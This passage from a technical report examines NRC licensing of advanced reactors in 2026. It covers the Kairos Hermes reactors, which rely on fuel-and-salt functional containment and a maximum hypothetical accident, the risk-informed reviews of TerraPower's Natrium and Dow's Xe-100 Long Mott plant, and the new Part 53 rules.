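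Oklo already has a smaller reactor running, the Groves Isotope Test Reactor in Texas. It started its first chain reaction in August 2026, less than a year after groundbreaking, and in November the DOE cleared it for unrestricted operation, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). Under the NRC's October rule, Oklo may be able to use DOE authorisations in a future NRC application.

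## Kairos Hermes: a bounding accident and containment by the fuel

For its Hermes test reactor, Kairos Power assumed an accident that would release radioactive material and calculated the dose to people nearby, whereas Oklo had argued that no credible accident would release any. Kairos applied for a construction permit in September 2021 and received it in December 2023. The NRC accepted that the fuel and coolant could serve in place of a pressure-tight containment building, but it let Kairos wait to prove much of this until it applies for an operating licence.

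### Fuel, pebbles and salt

Hermes will produce 35 MW of heat and no electricity. Kairos is building it in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to test a technology that it hopes to use later in commercial power plants. The fuel comes in TRISO (tristructural isotropic) particles, each less than a millimetre across. Dorman (2023), in *Staff’s Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*, described their structure to the Commission. From the inside out, each particle has:

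1. a kernel of uranium fuel, which slows the escape of fission products
2. a porous carbon buffer, where gases can collect without building up much pressure
3. an inner layer of dense carbon
4. a layer of silicon carbide, a hard ceramic
5. an outer layer of dense carbon

Kairos embeds the particles in a shell just below the surface of each carbon pebble. A fuel-free outer layer protects them from knocks and from the coolant, and a light centre makes the pebble float.

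The coolant is Flibe, a molten mixture of lithium fluoride and beryllium fluoride. It retains many of the fission products that escape the fuel, although gases pass through it almost immediately. Flibe stays liquid far above the reactor's normal operating temperature of up to 650°C, so the reactor can run near atmospheric pressure.

If Hermes loses power, electromagnetic clutches release three shutdown elements, which fall into the core. The salt then circulates by natural convection and carries heat to the vessel wall. Water in tubes outside the vessel absorbs this heat and boils off into the open air. The plant stores enough water for seven days. The decay heat over that time would boil away about 34 tonnes, by the formula in the first section. This cooling system runs whenever the reactor is above a set power, so, unlike the AP1000's, it doesn't have to start in an accident.

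### Containment without a sealed building

A reactor without high-pressure water has less need for a strong, sealed building. In September 2018, the NRC staff proposed a different approach, called functional containment, for reactors that don't use water as a coolant. Their paper, SECY-18-0096, defined it as one or more barriers that together effectively limit the release of radioactive material. The designer decides what each barrier must achieve in normal operation and in each category of accident, and designs it to that standard. The Commission approved the approach in December 2018.

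Hermes has five credited barriers. Four are in the fuel particle (the kernel, the two dense carbon layers and the silicon carbide layer), and the fifth is the salt. The pebble protects the particles, but neither it nor the reactor building is credited as a barrier.

The siting rule for test reactors was harder to apply. Under it, applicants assume a major release from the core and then account for the containment's "expected demonstrable leak rate". Engineers can measure a building's leak rate by pumping air into it, but they can't test a bed of fuel pebbles that way. Kairos therefore committed to test the fuel before use, monitor it during operation, and continually measure the radioactive material in the salt and in the argon gas above it. Dorman accepted these commitments as support for the assumed leak rate.

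The five barriers are not fully independent, because four of them are in the same tiny particle. A single manufacturing fault or episode of overheating could weaken several at once. But a cracked particle releases only its own small share of the radioactive material, while a hole in a containment building could release everything that had reached the building.

### What the fuel tests found

Most of the evidence for the coatings comes from the Advanced Gas Reactor (AGR) programme, which the US Department of Energy began in 2002. Researchers made TRISO particles at laboratory and engineering scale, irradiated them in a test reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, and heated them to simulate accidents. The particles got much hotter than Hermes fuel would in an accident, and stayed hot for longer. Earlier work in Germany, China and Japan also supports the design.

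The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Related to the Kairos Power LLC Construction Permit Application* (2023) relies on combined results from the first two AGR experiments. Heating the particles to as much as 1,600°C only slightly increased the fraction with failed coatings. The highest fuel temperature in Kairos's accident analysis is 1,150°C, which leaves a margin of 450°C.

The AGR results are upper limits at 95% confidence, because failures are too rare to measure precisely. If researchers tested 300,000 particles and none failed, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 would fail. A core contains so many particles that some would be defective even at this rate, and Kairos had to include them in its dose calculation.

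These tests are strong evidence about the particles at high temperatures, but they do not show whether a sudden jump in power could crack a coating that survives slow heating. The staff examined that question separately. The tests also do not show how a pebble behaves in Hermes, where it rubs against other pebbles, sits in molten salt and may have a shutdown element pushed past it. Kairos planned its own tests of the pebbles for wear, impact and oxidation.

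### The maximum hypothetical accident

Kairos did not choose a particular broken pipe or failed pump for its maximum hypothetical accident. It drew a curve of temperature against time that was meant to be hotter than any credible accident, and calculated what would escape:

1. **Starting inventory.** The fuel has kept all its fission products until the accident begins, yet the salt already contains as much radioactive material as the operating limits will allow. Both can't be fully true, so the calculation counts some material twice.
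2. **Heating.** The fuel is at 1,150°C for the first ten minutes. No more coatings fail, but fission products diffuse out of the particles faster than usual.
3. **Tritium and argon.** Neutrons turn some of the salt into tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which soaks into the graphite around the core. They also make argon gas radioactive. All the argon trapped in the graphite escapes at once, as does the tritium in the salt and pebbles. The remaining tritium follows within 24 hours.
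4. **Escape from the salt.** Bubbles burst at the surface and throw out fine droplets. Other fission products slowly evaporate.
5. **Escape from the building.** All the air in the building leaks out within two hours, and no filter cleans it. Kairos does assume that some airborne particles settle inside first.

Several inputs are deliberately pessimistic. To calculate the tritium, Kairos assumed a power of 50 MW instead of 35 MW, and ten years of uninterrupted running for a reactor that will operate for no more than four. It also assumed ten times as much tritium in the salt as experiments suggest.

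The temperature curve matters because diffusion depends so strongly on heat. For a spherical kernel of radius r, the standard solution gives the fraction F of an element that has escaped after time t:

F ≈ 6√(τ/π) − 3τ, where τ = Dt/r²

D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly the element moves through the kernel. The approximation works while τ is below 0.155, and analysts use another formula above that. When τ is 0.001, about 10% of the element has left the kernel, and a lower temperature that makes D ten times smaller reduces this to about 3%. In an intact particle, the element must then pass through the coatings, which hold nearly all of it. Most of the calculated release from the fuel therefore came from the few particles that had a manufacturing defect or had lost their silicon carbide layer during normal operation.

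Kairos calculated the dose at two distances and compared it with the siting limits for test reactors:

| Place | Distance from the reactor building | Exposure | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the exclusion area | 250 metres | First 2 hours | 25 rem to the whole body, 300 rem to the thyroid |
| Edge of the low population zone | 800 metres | 30 days | The same |

The NRC staff found the calculated doses "substantially below" these limits. Kairos's preliminary emergency plan concludes that no release would give anyone off site a dose above 1 rem to the whole body or 5 rem to the thyroid, the levels at which the EPA advises protective action. If that is right, the whole-body dose would be at most a twenty-fifth of the siting limit.

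The hypothetical accident is far from the worst imaginable. In Kairos's analysis, the protection system shuts down the reactor and stops the salt pump, the passive cooling works, and almost all the coatings hold. Kairos did not assume that a large share of the core's radioactive material escaped. Its argument therefore works only if temperatures in real accidents stay below the temperature curve, so Kairos still had to examine those accidents.

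### Fitting the other accidents underneath

Kairos analysed several groups of accidents and compared each with the hypothetical one:

| Accident | What might make it worse than the hypothetical one | Why the staff thought it was not |
|---|---|---|
| A control element pulls out of the core | A burst of extra power | The fuel stays below the temperature curve |
| The salt pump stops | Overheating, or salt freezing in the vessel | Natural circulation carries the heat away, and the salt stays liquid |
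| A large salt pipe breaks | Spray, splashing and evaporation from spilled salt | The fuel stays covered and heats up only slightly |
| A pebble-transfer line breaks | Pebbles burn slowly in air, and radioactive dust escapes | These releases are small next to the assumed tritium release |
| An earthquake breaks the less protected systems | Several stores of radioactive material release their contents together | Kairos can limit how much each system holds |

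In the first two cases, parts of the graphite or the space above the core exceeded the temperature curve for a few minutes. The staff accepted this because tritium takes hours to diffuse out of graphite and the fuel stayed within its limits. The staff's own rough calculations predicted lower peak fuel temperatures than Kairos's did.

The pipe break releases material in ways that the hypothetical accident leaves out. The staff judged that the hotter fuel and salt in the hypothetical accident more than compensated for these omissions. Kairos had not calculated a dose for the pipe break, and the staff did not require one for a construction permit. Their judgement is plausible given how little the fuel heats up, but only a full calculation can confirm it.

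Kairos also excluded some accidents altogether. One was the ejection of a control element, which could happen in a water-cooled reactor if high pressure shot the element out of the core. The pressure in Hermes is too low for this, so the exclusion is a benefit of an inherent feature.

A failure to shut down was harder to exclude. The shutdown elements have to push into a packed bed of pebbles, and in August 2022 the staff formally asked how Kairos would show that the elements could do this. Kairos promised to test all the elements together, and the staff will review the results with the operating licence. Kairos also excluded the loss of more than one of the four cooling trains, citing their passive design and operators' ability to monitor them while they run.

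An earthquake might shake the pebbles closer together and speed up the chain reaction. For this scenario, the staff relied on a published study of HTR-10, a small Chinese reactor that also uses pebbles, and asked for a detailed analysis of Hermes later.

### The limits behind the argument

The dose calculation holds only while the reactor stays within the conditions that Kairos assumed. Many of those conditions will become technical specifications, as the AP1000's manual controls did.

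| What Kairos has to limit | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Fuel temperature in an accident | Keeps the coatings intact and diffusion slow |
| Fission products and tritium in the salt | Sets how much the salt can release |
| Radioactive material in the argon above the salt | Escapes at the start of an accident |
| Gas bubbles in the salt | Throw out droplets when they burst |
| Air and other impurities | Can oxidise graphite and change how the salt behaves |
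| Fuel burnup and damaged pebbles | Affect how many particles have failed |

Most of the numerical limits will come with the final design. The limits on the salt are useful because operators can check the salt against them while the reactor runs. If the fuel is worse than expected, fission products should appear in the salt or gas, and operators can act before an accident.

### What the NRC left for the operating licence

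A construction permit requires only a preliminary design, and the NRC staff stated that their evaluation did not approve the safety of any design feature. They listed nine research and development tasks that Kairos must finish before construction ends. The tasks include testing the pebbles, the vessel's steel in hot salt, and the fluidic diodes, which steer the salt along its natural circulation path. Kairos must also validate its computer codes and develop instruments to monitor the salt's chemistry.

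The staff made no finding on the radiation dose in the control room because Kairos had not decided where to put the room. Kairos still has to show that water can't reach the salt and that, in the final design, no other accident would have worse consequences than the hypothetical one.

The ACRS recommended the permit in May 2023. Its letter, as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, lists low power, containment by the fuel and salt, and passive cooling among the design's key attributes. The committee found "large margins to regulatory siting criteria". It also wanted the NRC to examine, at the operating licence stage, whether graphite reacting with air could produce combustible gas.

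The permit's two conditions require Kairos to map the ground as it digs, in case water has dissolved cavities in the rock, and to carry out its quality assurance programme. Neither condition concerns the fuel or the salt, because the NRC was willing to judge those later. Waiting is reasonable because the permit does not allow Kairos to run the reactor. Still, Kairos bears a financial risk, because a test result could force it to change the design after it has built the plant.

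### How much came from being a test reactor

Kairos asked for no exemptions, whereas NuScale and Oklo had each requested several. This is partly because the NRC's rules for test reactors are more flexible. The staff reviewed Hermes under 1996 guidance for non-power reactors, which already provides for a maximum hypothetical accident. Kairos had submitted a topical report on a risk-informed way of choosing which accidents to analyze, but did not cite it in the Hermes application.

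The effect of Hermes's status as a test reactor is clearest in emergency planning. The NRC sets the size of a test reactor's emergency planning zone case by case, so Kairos could propose a zone ending at the site boundary without the years of work that NuScale put into a general method. The staff accepted the preliminary plan, which includes no off-site emergency organisation. Kairos still has to notify the public and the authorities of an emergency and make written arrangements with local support organisations.

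Hermes's design explains more of the relief on containment than its test reactor status does. The Commission's 2018 decision covered reactors that don't use water as a coolant, whether or not they produce power, and the idea has since reached power plants such as the gas-cooled Xe-100. *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Xe-100 received a construction permit on 9 November 2026. A large water-cooled reactor would gain little from test reactor status, because it couldn't meet the dose limits without a sealed building. Hermes's small size also helped, since a 35 MW core contains only about a hundredth of the short-lived fission products in a 3,400 MW one. Test reactor status let Kairos make a simpler argument, which succeeded because of the fuel, the salt and the low power.

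Kairos also benefited from its preparation. It had discussed eleven topical reports with the NRC and cited eight of them in its application. They covered the fuel, the salt, the materials and the method for calculating releases. NRC staff handled most of their questions through audits and sent only three formal requests for more information on safety. According to the NRC's *Construction Permit Application Review Documents for Hermes*, Kairos answered all three within about a month. Oklo, by contrast, had submitted its general methods only after the NRC questioned its application.

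### Hermes 2

In July 2023, before it had a permit for Hermes, Kairos applied to build two more reactors of the same power next to it. The new plant, Hermes 2, will use their heat to generate 20 MW of electricity and may run for up to 11 years. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2024) explains that Kairos marked every change from the Hermes safety report so the staff could focus on the differences. The staff again accepted the fuel and salt as containment, and found that the original hypothetical accident still covered the new plant.

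| | Hermes | Hermes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | September 2021 | July 2023 |
| NRC accepted it for review | November 2021 | September 2023 |
| Staff finished the safety evaluation | June 2023 | July 2024 |
| Construction permit | December 2023 | November 2024 |
| Time from application to permit | 26 months | 16 months |

The safety review of Hermes 2 took about ten months after the NRC accepted the application, based on the dates in the agency's *Construction Permit Application Review Documents for Hermes 2*. The Hermes review took more than 18 months, and reuse of that earlier work probably explains most of the difference. It also helped that the Commission held the mandatory hearing in writing and the staff prepared a shorter environmental document.

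Generating electricity also brought back a hazard that Hermes had avoided. Hermes 2 has a second loop of salt between the reactor and the steam system. If a steam tube broke, the pressure could damage the heat exchanger between the two salt loops and let water or salt from the second loop reach the reactor. Kairos added rupture disks, which burst to relieve the pressure, and classed them as safety-related. The staff could not yet confirm that the accident fell within the Hermes analysis. To get an operating licence, Kairos must show either that the heat exchanger's tubes don't need to be safety-related or that their failure isn't credible.

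Hermes 2 is also being licensed under the rules for test reactors, even though it will supply electricity. When Kairos applies for the operating licence, the staff will check that the reactor still qualifies under those rules.

### Construction in late 2026

Kairos has run a full-scale, electrically heated prototype of Hermes, pumping salt through it for more than 2,000 hours. World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026) reported in September that Hermes was under construction and that Kairos had broken ground on Hermes 2 in April. Kairos once expected Hermes to be operating in 2026, and in 2022 it told the NRC that the latest date for completing construction was December 2026.

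Hermes does not appear to have an operating licence as of early December 2026. The NRC's project page *Hermes*, last reviewed in August, lists only the construction permit. The staff have yet to judge the final design against the accident analysis that supported the permit.

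## Long Mott and Kemmerer: two power plants reviewed by a risk-informed method

Kairos could use the NRC's more flexible rules for test reactors. In 2026 the NRC also issued construction permits for two commercial power plants that are not cooled by water and have no conventional containment building. TerraPower plans one sodium-cooled reactor, Natrium, near Kemmerer, Wyoming. A subsidiary of the chemical company Dow plans four gas-cooled reactors at the Long Mott Generating Station in Texas.

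Both applicants built their safety cases with a method from the Licensing Modernization Project, an industry effort partly funded by the Department of Energy. NEI published the method as NEI 18-04 in August 2019, and the NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.233 in June 2020, though applicants may still use another method. Under NEI 18-04, an inherent feature earns credit if it makes an accident less likely or reduces its dose, because the designer can then classify less equipment as safety-related.

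### From a list of accidents to a list of equipment

The method has five main steps:

1. **List the event sequences.** The designer uses a PRA to follow each initial fault through everything that might work or fail afterwards, and groups similar sequences together.
2. **Plot frequency against dose.** For each group, the designer estimates how often it would happen at the whole plant, and what dose a person at the edge of the exclusion area would receive in 30 days.
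3. **Compare each point with a target line.** The rarer the sequence, the higher the dose that the line allows.
4. **Classify the equipment.** Equipment is safety-related if the designer relies on it to keep sequences on the right side of the line. A middle class, "non-safety-related with special treatment", covers other equipment that matters to risk or to defence in depth. The rest can meet ordinary industrial standards.
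5. **Check defence in depth.** A panel looks at whether the plant relies too heavily on one feature, and whether the layers of protection are independent.

The target line runs through these points:

| Frequency of the sequence | Target dose |
|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 1 rem |
| Once in 100 years | 1 rem |
| Once in 10,000 years | 25 rem |
| 5 times in 10 million years | 750 rem |

The line between these points is straight on a chart with logarithmic scales. It treats large accidents more strictly than a simple average would, because frequency multiplied by dose falls from 0.01 rem a year at the second point to 0.0025 at the third and about 0.0004 at the last. The dose at the last point is still 750 rem, which would kill most people if received quickly.

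The designer also adds up the risk from all the sequences. The average risk of early death within a mile of the plant must stay below 5 in 10 million a year. This limit comes from the NRC's goal that a plant should add no more than a thousandth to people's ordinary risk of accidental death. Long Mott Energy's *Environmental Report* (2025) puts that ordinary risk at 57.6 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a thousandth of which is 5.8 in 10 million.

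The new kind of analysis still includes the older kind. For every sequence expected between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, the designer repeats the calculation with pessimistic inputs and assumes that only safety-related equipment works. The dose must stay below 25 rem.

### One loss of cooling, with invented numbers

Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 20 years. Its active backup fails one time in 50, and its passive system fails one time in 1,000.

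| What happens | Frequency | Dose | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The active backup works | About once in 20 years | None | 1 rem |
| The backup fails and the passive system works | Once in 1,000 years | 0.02 rem | 5 rem |
| Both fail | Once in a million years | 30 rem | About 480 rem |

All three sequences meet the target. To classify the equipment, the designer removes one system at a time. Without the passive system, people at the boundary would receive 30 rem once in 1,000 years, six times the target, so the passive system has to be safety-related. Without the active backup, they would receive 30 rem once in 20,000 years, below the target of about 39 rem for that frequency. The backup therefore doesn't have to be safety-related, but the margin is so thin that the panel would probably want it in the middle safety class.

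If better fuel reduced the dose from 30 rem to 3 rem when all cooling fails, the plant would meet the 5 rem target even without the passive system. That system could then also leave the safety-related class, but the fuel would have to join it, and the applicant would have to prove that the fuel performs as claimed.

The method is weakest where its target line ends, at a frequency of 5 in 10 million years. If the designer estimated that the passive system fails one time in 2,500, the last sequence would happen 4 times in 10 million years, and the method would set no target for its dose, whether that was 30 rem or 3,000. Whether the target applies here depends on a factor of 2.5 in the estimated failure probability, and Westinghouse and the NRC found in the 1990s that the reliability of passive cooling is hard to estimate.

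### How Kemmerer used the cut-off

TerraPower applied for its construction permit in March 2024. It was the first company to use the method in an application for a power reactor, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*, a November 2025 letter that supported the permit.

Natrium will produce 840 MW of heat. The core sits in a large pool of liquid sodium, which carries the heat to a separate energy island, where tanks of molten salt store it and a turbine generates electricity. TerraPower classified everything on the energy island as non-safety equipment because it expects that no fault there would affect the reactor. The company also takes no credit for electrical power or operator action in reaching a safe shutdown.

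Like NuScale's zone-sizing method, this one requires the designer to check sequences below the cut-off for cliff-edge effects. The committee found TerraPower's preliminary safety report unclear about how the company would do this. TerraPower then promised to evaluate sequences that, at 95% confidence, might happen once in 10 million years or more often, as well as any that would give more than 1,000 rem at the boundary, however rare. It said it had not yet found a sequence with a dose high enough to need this treatment.

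The first test is more useful because it allows for error in the estimated frequency. The second applies only above a dose that would kill almost anyone who received it quickly. The committee accepted the approach for a construction permit and plans to check the results when TerraPower applies for an operating licence.

### Inherent feedback and the EBR-II tests

Natrium has two sets of control rods, which can fall in under gravity, or motors can drive them in. If the rods did not go in, the core's negative temperature coefficient would reduce the power. The fuel expands as it heats up, as in Oklo's first design, and the plate that holds the fuel assemblies also expands and spreads them apart. The power would settle at the level where heat production matches heat removal.

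The best evidence for this behaviour comes from EBR-II, the government reactor that Oklo also cites. On 3 April 1986, its operators at Argonne National Laboratory disabled the automatic shutdown for two tests, both starting at the reactor's full power of 62.5 MW. In the morning they cut the electricity to the main sodium pumps. The sodium leaving the core briefly became much hotter, then the core expanded and its power fell. In the afternoon they stopped removing heat from the sodium pool, and the reactor's power fell again as the pool warmed. Neither test damaged the fuel.

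A standard approximation shows why metal fuel helped. If the pumps stop, no rods move and the sodium enters the core at its usual temperature, the power settles where

A(P − 1) + B(P/F − 1) = 0

P is the power and F the flow of sodium, both as fractions of their normal values. A measures the feedback from the fuel being hotter than the sodium around it, and B the feedback from the sodium heating up as it passes through the core. Both are negative. Once P is close to zero, this gives

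P/F = 1 + A/B

P/F is also the ratio of the sodium's temperature rise in the core to its normal rise. Suppose sodium normally enters at 360°C and leaves at 510°C, a rise of 150°C. Metal conducts heat well, so metal fuel runs only a little hotter than the sodium, and A is small. If A/B is 0.3, the rise becomes 195°C and the sodium leaves at 555°C. Oxide fuel runs much hotter. If A/B is 2, the rise becomes 450°C and the sodium leaves at 810°C, not far below its boiling point of about 880°C.

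EBR-II therefore proved that a metal-fuelled core in a sodium pool can survive these two accidents without control rods, but not that Natrium's core can, because A and B depend on the particular core. Natrium's core is more than 13 times as powerful as EBR-II's. A smaller share of the neutrons escapes from a larger core, so expansion has less effect, and hot, thin sodium can speed up the chain reaction. The pumps at EBR-II also slowed down gradually, and nobody withdrew a control rod during the two tests.

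TerraPower's preliminary results are less reassuring than EBR-II's. If the control rods failed to shut the reactor down after the pumps lost power, or after one control rod was withdrawn by mistake, the company expects that some fuel rods could fail and release the gases inside them. It doesn't expect the fuel to melt or the sodium to boil. But the fuel could melt and the sodium could boil if several control rods were withdrawn together or both pumps seized at once.

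TerraPower plans to use an interlock to prevent more than one rod from withdrawing, and a pump design that lets sodium flow past a seized rotor to reduce the harm from a seizure. It had classed the interlock as non-safety equipment, even though the safety analysis assumes that only one rod moves. The company agreed to review that choice, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought it should. Hardware used to justify leaving an accident out of the analysis needs to be about as dependable as the claim it supports, a difficulty that Oklo's application had also raised.

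The committee also wanted TerraPower to state the uncertainty in its feedback calculations, which depend on how thousands of hot fuel rods bend against the structure that holds them. In particular, it wanted to know how far the core is from net positive feedback, in which heating would raise the power.

### Cooling by air

The formula in the first section gives Natrium a decay heat of about 9 MW an hour after shutdown and 4 MW after a day. Two systems can remove it. One cools the sodium in the intermediate loop with air and can work with or without power. The other runs all the time, so, like the one in Hermes, it doesn't have to start in an accident. Heat crosses the gap between the reactor vessel and a guard vessel around it, and air flowing past the outside of the guard vessel by natural convection carries the heat away.

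TerraPower still has to validate its models of the sodium's natural circulation and of the heat crossing the gap between the vessels. The air also travels through long passages that something outside the plant could block, and the committee wants TerraPower to show that it can keep them open.

### Natrium's containment

Earlier sodium-cooled designs had a containment structure with strict limits on leakage. Natrium uses functional containment, the approach the NRC accepted for Hermes. A safety-related boundary around the core and the sodium system must keep releases within the legal limits by itself. Barriers outside it serve as backup. These may leak more than in older designs, and some of their parts are not safety-related.

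Sodium supports this relief because it boils at such a high temperature that the core should stay covered, and because it stays near atmospheric pressure, like the salt in Hermes.

The argument also depends on excluding the "core disruptive accident" that designers of earlier sodium-cooled reactors considered. In such an accident, melting fuel moves into a more reactive arrangement, the power surges and the energy released threatens the containment. A 2022 IAEA study assumed that this would force 350 kilograms of sodium into the containment. TerraPower does not design for such an accident. It intends to show in its operating licence application that the accident isn't credible, partly because melted metal fuel is less likely than oxide to collect in a way that increases the reaction.

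The NRC's siting rule assumes a major release, which regulators have generally read as a substantial meltdown. Oklo had requested an exemption from this assumption. TerraPower didn't need one, because the NRC's 2024 guidance lets applicants use the doses from the new method's design basis accidents instead. This substitution may be the largest credit in the Kemmerer review, since an assumed meltdown usually forces a designer to provide a strong, leak-tight building. It also makes the result depend heavily on the PRA, which wasn't finished when the NRC issued the permit.

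The committee thought it "reasonable to expect" that TerraPower could justify functional containment fully at the next stage. Its list of unfinished work is long, though:

- Sodium fires are hard to extinguish, so TerraPower owes more detail on barriers, fire models and fire protection.
- The exchanger that passes heat from sodium to salt is one of the least mature parts of the plant. A leak could let the two react.
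- The reactor will rest on bearings that soften earthquakes, and the pipes that connect it to the rest of the plant must cope with the movement. The shaking may also affect the chain reaction.

### Long Mott's pebbles and helium

Long Mott's four reactors are Xe-100s, designed by X-energy, and each produces 200 MW of heat. They use the same kind of coated fuel particles as Hermes, pressed into pebbles, but their coolant is helium. The plant would send steam and electricity to Dow's chemical works at Seadrift.

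Helium doesn't burn, boil or react with the fuel. If the blowers that circulate it stop, the heat passes from pebble to pebble and through the surrounding graphite to the vessel wall. This works only in a fairly narrow core. In a simple cylinder that produces heat evenly, the centre is hotter than the surface by

ΔT = qR²/4k

where q is the heat produced in each cubic metre, R the radius and k the conductivity. Doubling the radius makes the difference four times as large. Gas-cooled designs of this kind therefore stay small, and a customer that wants 800 MW of heat buys four of them. Operators also add fresh pebbles while the reactor runs, so the core never needs a large surplus of fuel that a control rod accident could release.

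The method counts the four reactors together. A sequence that happens twice in 10 million years at each reactor happens 8 times in 10 million years at the plant, which puts it above the cut-off. NuScale's method for emergency planning zones applied its cut-off to each module separately.

For Long Mott, the NRC lists the functional containment barriers as the fuel kernel, its coatings, the material of the pebble and the helium pressure boundary, meaning the vessels and pipes that hold the gas. The helium pressure boundary replaces the salt in Hermes but is weaker in one respect. The helium is under high pressure, so a broken pipe would remove this barrier and blow out any radioactive dust in the circuit. The other three barriers are all inside the pebbles. However, the gas would escape before the fuel had time to heat up, leaving little pressure to carry out anything the fuel released later.

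### The HTR-PM tests

China's HTR-PM, a plant similar to Long Mott, is already operating at Shidaowan in Shandong province. It has two pebble-bed reactors cooled by helium and fuelled with coated particles. Zhang Zuoyi and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in *Joule* in 2024 that they had tested the loss of cooling in both reactors, on 13 August and 1 September 2023. Each reactor was producing 200 MW of heat, which is 80% of its full power and the same as an Xe-100 at full power. The researchers cut off the powered cooling and measured temperatures in the structures around the core. Both reactors cooled naturally, without an emergency cooling system.

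These are the only such tests in a commercial-scale plant, and they directly support the claim about decay heat. They provide less evidence about the release of radioactive material. Engineers cannot fit thermometers to the moving pebbles, so they calculate the temperature of the hottest fuel from measurements elsewhere. The tests also simulated a loss of cooling, not a break in the helium circuit. The fuel would get hotter after a break because the thinner gas would carry away less heat. X-energy will also use a different core and its own fuel.

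### Does the fuel replace a building?

In *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2026) called the Long Mott permit "reckless". His main objection is that the design relies almost entirely on the fuel to hold radioactive material in severe accidents, an ability that "has never been demonstrated". X-energy argues that the coating on each fuel particle serves as its containment and stays stable at very high temperatures.

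Lyman's statement goes too far as a claim about the fuel particles, because very few failed in the furnace tests described in the Hermes section. His concern is more justified for the reactor as a whole. Those tests used sample batches, and Long Mott needs the same quality from a factory that fills four cores and keeps refuelling them for decades. The steam generators also hold water at a higher pressure than the helium, so a broken tube could push steam into the core, where it would corrode the hot graphite. A sealed building would help even if the designers had misjudged one of these problems, which is the usual argument for defence in depth.

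Lyman's dispute is partly with the Commission's 2018 decision on functional containment. What remained for Long Mott was whether X-energy's barriers are good enough.

A local environmental group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, also tried to challenge the fuel, and requested a hearing in August 2025. In January 2026 the NRC's licensing board let the group intervene, which the group attributed to its financial concerns (ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026)), but ruled its claims about fuel testing inadmissible. The group asked the Commission to review that ruling, and Long Mott Energy (2026), Dow's subsidiary, opposed the request in August 2026. A ruling on admissibility decides whether a challenger has raised a specific, supported dispute with the application, not whether the fuel will perform as X-energy expects.

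### What the NRC found at Long Mott

NRC staff had examined much of the Xe-100 before the application arrived. They approved its principal design criteria with limitations and conditions, and the ACRS wrote a letter in July 2025 on X-energy's method for calculating the source term. The staff also read a draft of the safety report. *Project Long Mott Draft PSAR Readiness Assessment Observations* sorts the problems they found into categories, the first of which covers outright gaps. NuScale had gone through a similar check before its second review.

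The formal application still relied on regional data, rather than site measurements, for some of the information about the ground and surroundings. The NRC accepted it in May 2025 on the understanding that Long Mott Energy would supply the site measurements later, and that these would only confirm the company's assumptions.

The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026) found "reasonable assurance" that the final design would conform to the design basis with an adequate margin for safety. The staff wrote that the application generally followed the guidance for reactors not cooled by water, with "acceptable variances". The ACRS reported on the novel parts of the safety case on 16 October, two weeks before the staff published its evaluation.

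The fuel may also qualify Long Mott for a much smaller emergency planning zone. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) gives an expected radius of 400 metres, which would cover about half a square kilometre, roughly a 1,600th of the area of a 10-mile zone. The smaller zone would be unusually valuable because Dow's chemical works is next door, and Dow would otherwise have to fit its operations into a large evacuation plan.

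### Permits now, proof later

Lyman also argued that the NRC finished early only by postponing safety questions it should have resolved before allowing construction, and that the Trump administration had imposed an 18-month limit on reviews, however complex the application. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, said by contrast that the schedule proved the agency "can do rigorous safety reviews on predictable timelines".

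10 CFR 50.35 allows the NRC to leave questions open until the operating licence stage, as it did for Hermes. An owner can settle most unfinished details late in the project, for example by adding an interlock or tightening a limit on the fuel. But building a pressure-tight containment around a finished reactor would be extremely expensive, and perhaps impossible, so the NRC may find it hard to demand one when it reviews the operating licence.

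| | Kemmerer | Long Mott |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | One Natrium | Four Xe-100s |
| Heat produced | 840 MW | 800 MW |
| Application | March 2024 | March 2025 |
| NRC began its formal review | May 2024 | May 2025 |
| Staff finished the safety evaluation | December 2025 | October 2026 |
| Construction permit | March 2026 | November 2026 |

The staff finished each safety evaluation a month ahead of schedule, though the deadlines did not depend on inherent safety.

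The Commission authorised the Kemmerer permit on 4 March 2026. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* describes it as the first approval of a commercial reactor without water cooling in more than 40 years. Long Mott received its permit on 9 November, the NRC's third for an advanced reactor that year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

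As of early December 2026, neither plant has an operating licence, so neither owner can load fuel. Dow hasn't decided whether to build Long Mott. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. If its board approves the project, construction could begin later this decade and the reactors could start early in the next.

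## Part 53 and the proposed Part 57: credit written into the rules

TerraPower and Dow earned credit through an optional method, under licensing rules written for large water-cooled plants. In 2026 the NRC began writing such credit into its rules. Part 53, a new licensing route for any type of commercial reactor, took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 57, a simpler route for very small reactors, was still a proposal in early December.

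### Why exemptions are slow and uncertain

Under the older rules, an applicant whose design doesn't fit a requirement usually has to ask for an exemption. The new rule, eCFR's *Part 53* (2026), keeps the same basic test for granting one. An exemption must be lawful, must not put the public at undue risk and must be consistent with national security. The applicant must also show "special circumstances", for example that the requirement would serve no purpose in its case, or that complying would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the requirement.

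The first of these circumstances suits inherent safety, since a rule about power for cooling pumps serves no purpose in a plant without pumps. But the applicant and the NRC have to agree on the rule's purpose, which NuScale and the staff failed to do over criterion 27. An exemption also covers only one design, so the next vendor has to make its own case without knowing how much relief it will get.

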